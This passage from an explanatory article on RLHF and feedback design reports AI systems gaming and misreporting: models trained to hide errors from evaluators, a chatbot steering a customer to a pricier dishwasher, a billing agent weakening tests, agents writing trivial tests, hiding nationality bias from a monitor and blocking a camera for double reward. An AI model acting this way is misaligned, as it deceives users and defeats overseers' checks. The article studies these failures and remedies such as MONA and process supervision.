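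The checks before release failed in a similar way. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. A user trial like this collects mostly foresight feedback, so it is unlikely to reveal a fault caused by training on such feedback. The expert testers did better, although they didn't see any consequences either, which suggests that experienced evaluators can sometimes recognise a bad answer that its recipient likes.

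OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes, which involved the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. The episode fits the theory well, but it does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the timing of the ratings.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

A customer who buys the wrong television has made a poor prediction. Evaluators can also be wrong about what has already happened, because much of an AI system's work takes place out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what an AI learns from RLHF in that case.

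In their model, the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log, and judges the work by its average value across the events that could have produced that observation, weighted by how likely each seems. Standard RLHF treats this judgement as if it were about what actually happened, so it trains the policy to produce work that looks good to the evaluator.

In one example, an assistant installs graphics software. It can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

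This example uses made-up numbers to show how the assistant learns to hide errors. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 and leaves the same log whether or not the assistant hides errors. A failure is worth −2 if the user can see it and −5 if it is hidden, because the user doesn't know to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The evaluator thinks an empty log means a skipped installation with 80% probability and a hidden failure with 20%, so it values the empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

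| | Real average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Hide errors | (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5 | (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.5 |

Training rewards hiding errors, even though hiding them is worse for the user. If the evaluator suspected a hidden failure more than 40% of the time, an empty log would look worse than a visible error, and training would no longer reward hiding errors.

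Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy gets a better rating by making evaluators overestimate it more. They also describe an opposite failure, overjustification, in which the policy gives up real performance to stop evaluators from underestimating it. For example, if evaluators are too suspicious of empty logs, an assistant may fill the log with detail that nobody wants to read.

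They prove that one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best and would reject the policy that is. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.) The reasoning is short. For any policy,

apparent value = real value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

RLHF selects a policy that appears to have a higher value than the truly best policy but actually has a lower one. Compared with the best policy, it must therefore lead human evaluators to overestimate its value more or underestimate it less. The same reasoning applies to events outside the policy's control, so training can also teach a policy to hide bad luck.

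If developers knew exactly what an evaluator believes after each observation, they could try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see by working backwards from the judgements to the evaluator's real preferences. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong action, and the correction fixed three, one of them by luck. The correction cannot always work, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the instruction that hides errors, so no judgement based on the log can show that the evaluator would object to that instruction. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea with a simpler description of belief, in which the evaluator adds up the good and bad features of the work, weighting each by how strongly they believe it is present.

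Waiting for the consequences can provide some of the missing information. The user discovers the hidden failure when they start a program that needs the graphics software, and a rating given then would penalise hiding it. This depends on the user finding out without relying on the AI. Lang and colleagues' analysis excludes systems that report their own results, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the balance is growing. Such a system could influence a rating given a year later as easily as one given on the first day.

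### Good decisions with bad results

Knowing how a decision turned out can bias people's judgment of its quality. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. They had the same information about the risks both times and had been told to judge the quality of the thinking.

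Across all the cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. They found a larger effect, which was present even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Hindsight feedback on a single piece of advice will sometimes reward luck. If the ratings are numbers, luck matters less as they accumulate, because their average reflects how well the advice works on average. Preference labels are more of a problem, because they record only which answer did better, not by how much. Suppose advice A saves the user $10 in 95% of cases and costs them $1,000 in the other 5%, while advice B changes nothing. On average, A loses $40.50. But an evaluator who sees one result for each will prefer A in 95% of comparisons,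 and a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula will score A about 2.9 points higher. An evaluator who knew the odds but had seen no results would have chosen B.

Rare disasters are also easy to miss. If each case has a 5% risk of a bad result, there is a 36% chance that 20 cases in a row will include none. Unlike in real life, the same decision can be played out hundreds of times in a simulation, so the evaluator can see the whole range of results.

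Baron and Hershey accepted that evaluators should sometimes consider outcomes. Outcomes are useful evidence when the decision maker knew things that the evaluator does not, especially when decision makers have reason to mislead the people who judge them. Their experiment removed this justification by giving the students all the information the physician had. The shopping chatbot, by contrast, can see product features that the customer cannot, and training on immediate ratings rewards it for exploiting the difference. So the case for rating with hindsight is strong when evaluators cannot check an answer and much weaker when they can already see everything relevant to the decision.

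### Consequences that nobody sees

Many consequences appear too late to be useful in training. The effects of career advice may take years to appear, and by then other events have contributed to them and the chatbot that gave the advice is no longer in use. A simulator can replace observation of these effects only as far as it can predict them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

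Users cannot notice some other consequences. In the study with 200 people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly told them that no suitable product existed, their second rating could not have reflected the error. The measure of true utility also misses this error, because it gives 0 to everyone who leaves without buying, whether or not the shop had what they needed. A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would therefore score 0, which is better than the RLHF chatbot's score.

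Liang and colleagues also show a conversation in which a chatbot trained with hindsight did not answer honestly. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot said the $950 model was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. Because it had the racks, the customer would be satisfied when it arrived and would never learn about the cheaper one. In training, the simulated customer had learned about the product it bought but not about the alternatives, so training did little to reward truthfulness about them.

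Hindsight removes the reward for a false statement only if the consequences expose it. Training that penalises only the errors users discover can shift a policy towards errors that stay hidden. In what Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, the evaluator receives full information about the outcome. That is easy to arrange in a simulated shop with three products, but outside the simulation, somebody would have to find out what the alternatives were and what would have happened if the user had chosen one. Another remedy is to judge the individual steps of the work, which can catch a fault that has no visible consequences, provided the evaluator can see the step and has time to examine it.

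## Judging each step or only the result

Outcome supervision trains a system on a judgement of the final result only, while process supervision trains it on judgements of the individual steps. The choice between them is separate from timing, because people can give either kind of judgement during the work or after it:

| | During the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one step | A trainer presses "bad" as a robot turns the wrong way | A reviewer marks step 9 of a log as wrong |
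| Judging the whole | A supervisor takes over because a robot has made no progress for a minute | A set of tests passes or fails the finished program |

Most step labels for mathematics come from people who read a solution after a language model has finished writing it, so process supervision is usually retrospective.

### What the labellers of PRM800K saw

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels for individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, was easy to check and moved the solution forward. They marked it neutral if it met only the first two conditions, and negative otherwise.

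In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers rated steps while the model was still building the solution. The model proposed several next steps, the labeller rated each one, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step. If every proposal was bad, the labeller could write a step instead. This feedback was live because the ratings determined what came next. In the main phase, the model wrote the whole solution first. The labeller then rated its steps in order and stopped at the first negative one.

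Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not provide a worked solution, to avoid steering labellers towards one method. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase ended in the right answer, because the researchers had deliberately picked convincing ones with wrong answers. A labeller who noticed this had good reason to keep looking for a mistake. The labels are therefore weak evidence of how well people judge a step when nobody knows the answer yet.

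A year earlier, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had given their annotators even more information. The annotators saw the problem, a correct reference solution and the model's complete solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained wrong information or if reaching the correct solution required undoing it.

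### What each kind of label teaches

An outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs with the same target at every point in a solution, so it had to infer where a wrong solution went wrong. A process-supervised reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08.

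For the billing agent that weakened a test at step 9 and passed all tests at step 30, the labels would look like this, assuming that the reviewer recognises the edit as cheating:

| Steps | Outcome label | Step labels, Uesato and colleagues' rule | Step labels, Lightman and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8: attempted repairs | Passed | Correct | Correct |
| 9: weakens the test | Passed | Incorrect | Incorrect |
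| 10–30: tidies up, writes a summary | Passed | Incorrect | None |

Uesato and colleagues' labels record whether all the steps so far are correct, so every step after a mistake also counts as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first mistake, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. Step labels then give the same information as outcome labels for a correct solution, and add only the location of the first mistake for a wrong one.

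### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose answers are whole numbers. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong, and had people check solutions with correct answers to see how many contained a faulty step.

The process-supervised model learned to imitate complete human solutions. The outcome-supervised model started from five worked examples, then generated many solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer, whatever their reasoning. In the tests, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer was either the most common one or one chosen with the help of a reward model.

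| Training | How the software chose | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process-supervised reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

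Both kinds of training produced about equally good final answers, but training on final answers alone produced worse reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still arrived at 12. The rates of faulty reasoning are rough, because people checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The rates in the first two rows were 4.8% and 7.9% when a fault counted only if both raters saw it, and 18.0% and 31.7% when one rater was enough.

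The outcome-supervised reward model was surprisingly good at judging steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than calculating the answer. Further training with this reward model instead of the plain answer check cut faulty reasoning in the outcome-supervised model from 12.4% to 5.5%.

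They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to a right answer. In the billing example, a wrong step leads directly to a passing result, so a reward model trained on test results could learn to reward weakening tests.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels. Their process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had trained on very different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both methods. To save money, they used the large process-supervised model instead of people to label these solutions.

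Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model came next, and answer checks came last because they also reward correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Part of the advantage of step labels over answer checks therefore comes from catching that reasoning, and the rest from showing where the first error is. Lightman and colleagues think a few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels, which would explain why Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment can't show what it would learn from step labels.

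### Step-level reward models since 2025

Much of the training for mathematics and programming now relies on automatic checks of the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the developers had tried reward models that score each step early on, but abandoned them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. They also concluded that such a model inevitably leads to reward hacking and needs its own retraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar problem with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores could rise while performance on complex reasoning got worse.

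Checking only results leaves the reasoning unsupervised. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that training on results alone does not ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer, or that a reader could use it to verify the answer. Some developers therefore check both. In *PRIME* (2026), a large language model judged the reasoning as well as the final answer during training. Average accuracy rose from 37.12% to 41.70% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.15% to 47.07% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The method in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) extracts individual claims from the reasoning and compares them with known facts, rather than relying on a general impression of each step.

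Combining step and outcome rewards doesn't always help. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared five rewards for training small models on GSM8K problems. Step rewards alone gave the highest accuracy, 63.73%. A mix of one tenth step reward and nine tenths outcome reward did worse than outcome reward alone.

Models can now also learn to judge steps without human step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that judges every step and then the final answer, but is rewarded in training only for judging the answer correctly. After training on 3,200 solutions, it scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests how well models judge steps in mathematical solutions. It outscored every trained step-level reward model in the comparison. The result fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to check steps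 from outcome labels.

Another method has a model finish a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by how often the result is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers working on agents also estimate an action's value from eventual outcomes, because it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. These labels are as fine-grained as human step labels but have the same faults as the outcome measure. The billing agent's edit at step 9 would get a high score, because runs that continue from it usually pass.

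### Approval without waiting for the outcome

Even an accurate step label may fail to stop cheating if training adds it to a reward for the result. Suppose the billing agent gets 1 point for passing the tests, and a reviewer's objection to the edit subtracts 0.4. The cheating run scores 0.6 and an honest run that fails scores 0, so training still favours the edit. A penalty above 1 would reverse this, but if reviewers notice only half of these edits, the penalty has to exceed 2. The agent could also score higher by making the edits harder to notice.

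Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop the later reward from reaching the earlier step. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. It trains the agent as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The prediction must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.
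3. Training adjusts the agent's choice at this step using only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.
4. The agent takes the next step and the process repeats. Later rewards never affect the training of earlier steps.

Leaving out discounts, the two methods train the choice at step i to maximise different totals:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

MONA: r(i) + approval(i)

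TAMER also optimized only one step ahead, but MONA does so as a safety measure. The overseer's approval is foresight feedback, but it doesn't have to be quick. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could base it on a prediction market or even a whole research project.

Their first experiment is close to the billing example. A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing those tests. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the programming reward. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get full marks, and the agent's programs pass 70% of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones:

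| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total that trains test writing, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Total that trains test writing, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In this example, MONA removes the reason to prefer trivial tests without penalising them. Both methods used the same reward scheme and differed only in how far back a reward could reinforce earlier actions. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced an agent that cheated on a sorting problem. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

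In the second experiment, the agent summarised a made-up loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, the labels for correct decisions matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A decision scored 1 point if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

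The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and a second agent, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, scored higher. The monitor almost never objected to either. The second agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, the second agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

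In the third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box going in. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in two boxes for a double reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the data released for this experiment, that a neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent cheated in 0.0% and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

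### The price of looking one step ahead

The overseer in the camera experiment was unrealistically good because Farquhar and colleagues calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to perform well. Heath replaced the perfect approval with predictions from trained models. The best run never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These trials ran for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so they can't show how well learned approval would do with full training.

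An AI trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder until the game showed it was brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because an overseer who thinks it is a blunder would not approve it. In theory, perfect approval would lead MONA to the best possible policy, so the loss depends on how far ahead the overseer can see. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought AI systems at the time probably didn't need MONA.

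The approval must not depend on outcomes. In another loan experiment, a separate, fixed model decided each loan from the agent's summary, and that model's score served as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected decisions again.

Showing evaluators simulated consequences and using MONA address different kinds of cheating, although the arguments for them appear to conflict. Simulated consequences help when an answer misleads the person rating it, while MONA helps when an early step corrupts a later measurement, so that a good result is no longer good evidence. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, for example, the agent could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making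 steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Collecting step labels is expensive, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) argues that a run's total score can contain nearly as much information. Suppose one run consists of actions A and B and scores 1, while another consists of A and C and scores 0.4. If a run's score is the sum of fixed rewards for its steps, B must be worth 0.6 more than C. With enough overlapping runs, software can fit a reward to every action in every situation, then train a policy as if people had labelled each step.

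Jia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the fitted rewards misjudge the average total of a new policy by no more than a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs in the data, M is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C, which measures coverage, is the highest ratio of how often the new policy takes any given action in any given situation to how often the policy that produced the data did.

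People expected outcome data to be much worse mainly because of coverage. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always picks the first option makes each of those choices twice as often as they appear in the data, so C is 2. But the full sequence of ten first options appears, on average, only once in 1,024 random runs. Earlier analyses of outcome data depended on this larger number, which doubles with every extra step. Jia and colleagues show that the analysis needs only C.

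The result holds only if the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one and the runs are collected in advance from a fixed policy. The number of runs needed for the same guarantee also grows quickly with task length, increasing eightfold when the number of steps doubles and C stays the same.

The better coverage measure often doesn't help with language models. It helps only if different runs pass through the same situations, but a language model's situation usually includes everything it has written so far. Two runs that differ at the first word never share a situation after that, so C becomes as large as the ratio for whole sequences. The same applies to a coding agent that reads its full history before each action.

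The totals must also measure what the developer wants. If every run that weakens the test gets full marks, the fitted rewards will reproduce that mistake. Jia and colleagues show that step labels may add little when the outcome measure is accurate. MONA is meant for cases in which the measure is inaccurate.

They also found a problem with scoring each step by the total expected from that point on, the quantity Q in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent can solve a task now for a reward of 1, or wait one step and solve it for 0.8:

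| | Solve now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Q as the step reward | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Advantage as the step reward | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.2 + 0 = −0.2 |

Adding up Q counts the delayed reward twice, so training would favour waiting. The advantage avoids this by subtracting V, which in this case comes from a policy that solves the task immediately. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage as the step reward preserves the best policy, whichever policy a developer uses to calculate V. MONA avoids the double counting by never adding up approval from several steps.

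### A hint at the point of error

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, combines a reward for the whole run with corrections to single steps. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is hard to tell from the final reward which decision helped or hurt. If the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" message and carries on. One such error among hundreds of tool calls hardly changes the final reward.

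To correct it, the training process goes back to that point in the run and inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the missing tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then teaches the model to match these new probabilities without the hint. If the model chose the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint and 1% with it, training would push the 30% towards 1%. The correction applies only to that turn, and the model is still also trained on the reward for the whole run.

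Like a takeover, the hint provides an action to copy, but the model produces that action itself. The method can therefore teach the model to do reliably what it already does when reminded, but is less suited to teaching something the model can't do at all. For the billing agent, a hint at step 9 might tell it to leave the tests alone and report any that seem faulty. Someone could write this hint after reading the finished log, so the correction can use information from later in the run and still apply to the exact step where the mistake happened.

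Cursor used hints for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but did not publish a comparison with training without hints. The agent still found ways to cheat during training. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, it once recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. A hint can correct a mistake only after someone or something has noticed it, and Cursor discovered this one with separate monitoring tools.

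### What step approval misses

Some harm is visible only across several steps. Suppose the billing agent copies customer records into a temporary folder at step 4 to reproduce the fault, and at step 17 makes that folder public so a testing service can read it. A reviewer who sees one step at a time might approve both. MONA would give the agent no incentive to plan this combination, but would not penalise it for doing so by accident. In the loan experiment, even a reviewer who read a whole run might have found nothing wrong, because each summary was plausible by itself. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared summaries of applications that differed in nationality.

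A solution can also stall when every step is acceptable. In the early phase of PRM800K, each solution was built from steps that labellers had approved, and it often got stuck in a long run of reasonable remarks that made hardly any progress. Lightman and colleagues gave this as one of the problems with that phase, after which they switched to complete solutions.

The opposite error is to reject a correct step. PRM800K's labellers had to mark a step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to check it, even if it was correct. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a similar rule for step labels in other subjects. These rules encourage clear explanations, but they also teach the reward model to give low scores to correct steps that are hard to follow. Other correct steps look wrong until the reviewer sees what follows. For example, a coding agent may need to break a working program temporarily to reorganise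 it, or change a faulty test.

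## Collecting feedback once or throughout training

Each label describes the work of one version of a policy, whether it covers a single step or the final result. Training then changes the policy, so the mistakes that labels can correct depend on whether developers collect them all beforehand or throughout training.

### Why labels go stale

A reward model predicts evaluators' preferences well only for behaviour similar to its training examples. Suppose evaluators compare answers of 100 to 300 words and usually prefer the longer one because it leaves less out. The reward model may learn that every extra 100 words is worth one point. That fits the labels, but a policy trained on these scores may soon write answers of 1,000 words, which the evaluators would have disliked. The labels don't record that dislike because the original policy never wrote answers that long.

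Training also makes such errors matter more, because it favors the highest-scoring answers, which include those the reward model overrates. An error that affected one answer in a thousand at the start can affect most answers by the end.

Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved by its KL divergence from the original:

drift = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), over answers y that the current policy writes.

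Here π(y) is the probability the current policy gives an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability the original gave it. A drift of 2.3 means the current policy is typically about ten times as likely to write its answers as the original was. The usual RLHF penalty for drifting is based on this quantity, and it slows the move away from labelled behaviour without adding any labels.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested how far a policy can exploit its reward model. They split their preference labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores were similar early in training, but later the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The policy was probably exploiting flaws specific to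 the model it was trained on.

### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of stale labels in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two clips, each one or two seconds long, showed better behaviour. A reward model learned from the answers while the agent was still training. They requested labels throughout training but less often as it went on, with the rate about halving each time the training time doubled.

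In one test, the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning of training instead. The agents did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In the table tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the situations the agent met changed as it learned. Clips from early in training probably show many lost points and few won ones, which would explain why the reward model didn't learn to reward winning.

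A program supplied the labels in this test and always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so the result can't be due to careless evaluators. The timing of labels is harder to control with real people. One simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that contractors who worked at uneven rates sometimes concentrated their labels on a narrow part of a game.

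### Retraining on new comparisons

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected feedback on language models in repeated rounds. In each round, they trained the best policy they could, had paid workers compare its answers, added the new labels to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy on all of them. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

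To check that the benefit didn't come just from more data, they trained two policies with identical settings on sets of labels of about the same size. One set contained about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. The other had about 15,000 of the same kind, 15,000 from models that wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest score, and 15,000 from the updated RLHF policies. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

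Better answers are also harder to compare. The final reward model predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time for the early models' answers but only 67% for the updated policies' answers.

Collecting feedback repeatedly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small language models, using a larger reward model in place of human evaluators. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the simulated evaluator's scores shrank with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three. Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones.

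Wolf and colleagues also found that policies that had already exploited a faulty reward model were hard to repair by further training, even after the reward model was updated with new labels. Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable, though it discarded whatever the policy had learned.

### Fresh answers without fresh labels

In 2023, direct preference optimisation, or DPO, made it easy to train on a fixed set of labels. It skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly. For each labelled pair, it minimises

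−log σ(β · [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may drift. This is the Bradley-Terry penalty with β · log(π / π₀) in place of the reward model's score. It falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The penalty can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's drops to an eighth of its previous value, the ratio between them quadruples and the penalty falls. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not have labels.

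Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared fixed and fresh data using a close relative of DPO. A large model labelled an initial set of answer pairs in place of human evaluators. The offline method trained a policy on these pairs. The online method used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new pairs that the policy wrote during training. The online method therefore used fresh answers but no further labels from the large model.

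For the same amount of drift, the online policies generally did better on all four sets of tasks, and their best results were higher. Both methods got worse if training went on too long. The preference model also became less accurate as the online policy's answers moved away from those the preference model had learned from, so generating new answers did not keep the original labels from becoming outdated.

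To isolate the effect of timing, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new copy of the policy on them in shuffled order. Training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the run, but the copy trained on shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training. The exception was one set of tasks, taken from a public chatbot comparison site, where it came much closer to the online result. The pairs and labels were the same in both cases, so the difference came from when the policy saw them. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers need to be recent but not brand new.

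Better-written answers did not solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues trained the starting policy on a fixed set of answers from a fully trained online policy, and it improved only slightly. Answers close to what it would already write worked better.

### How fresh is fresh enough

Researchers at Meta varied the age of the data directly. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and changed how often they updated the copy that wrote the answers. An automatic checker marked the mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two tests:

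| Copy that writes the answers | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Never updated (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Updated every 100 training steps | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Updated every step | 58.7 | 39.6 |

The last three rows are about equal, so data up to 100 steps old was nearly as useful as new data. For general chat requests, updating every 5 or 10 steps also worked nearly as well as updating every step, but training was unstable with updates every 100 steps. The amount of delay that works therefore depends on the task and the training settings.

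A fixed reward model scored the chat answers and favored longer ones, so the policies learned to write longer and longer answers. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by accounting for length when they chose which version of a policy to keep. Here too, generating fresh answers did not correct the bias of a fixed reward model.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, refreshed the labels as well. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on choices made by a simulated evaluator, a larger model that had learned from human feedback. One version collected all its labels on the original policy's answers. Another refreshed its policy after every 25,600 choices, and a third updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64. The second and third versions did much better than the first.

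Asghari and colleagues' best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. It updated after every 64 choices, but it also picked the most informative pairs by finding answers on which 100 small variants of the reward model disagreed. The tenfold reduction therefore reflects both fresher labels and more informative pairs. They project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

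Continuous updating can also make training collapse. With earlier online methods, the policy improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal, so that overall the signals reinforced the policy's behavior slightly more than they discouraged it.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that asking for judgements throughout training costs more. As a compromise, it generates one batch of answers from the current model before training and mixes it with older data. *SVSR* (2026) describes another compromise, in which a stronger model judges new answers at regular intervals. The order of old and new data also matters. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that training on fresh answers first and older ones last works poorly.

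### Labels from ordinary work

Most of these experiments used automatic judges because having people label answers continuously is too slow and expensive. Companies can avoid much of the cost by collecting feedback from people who already use the system.

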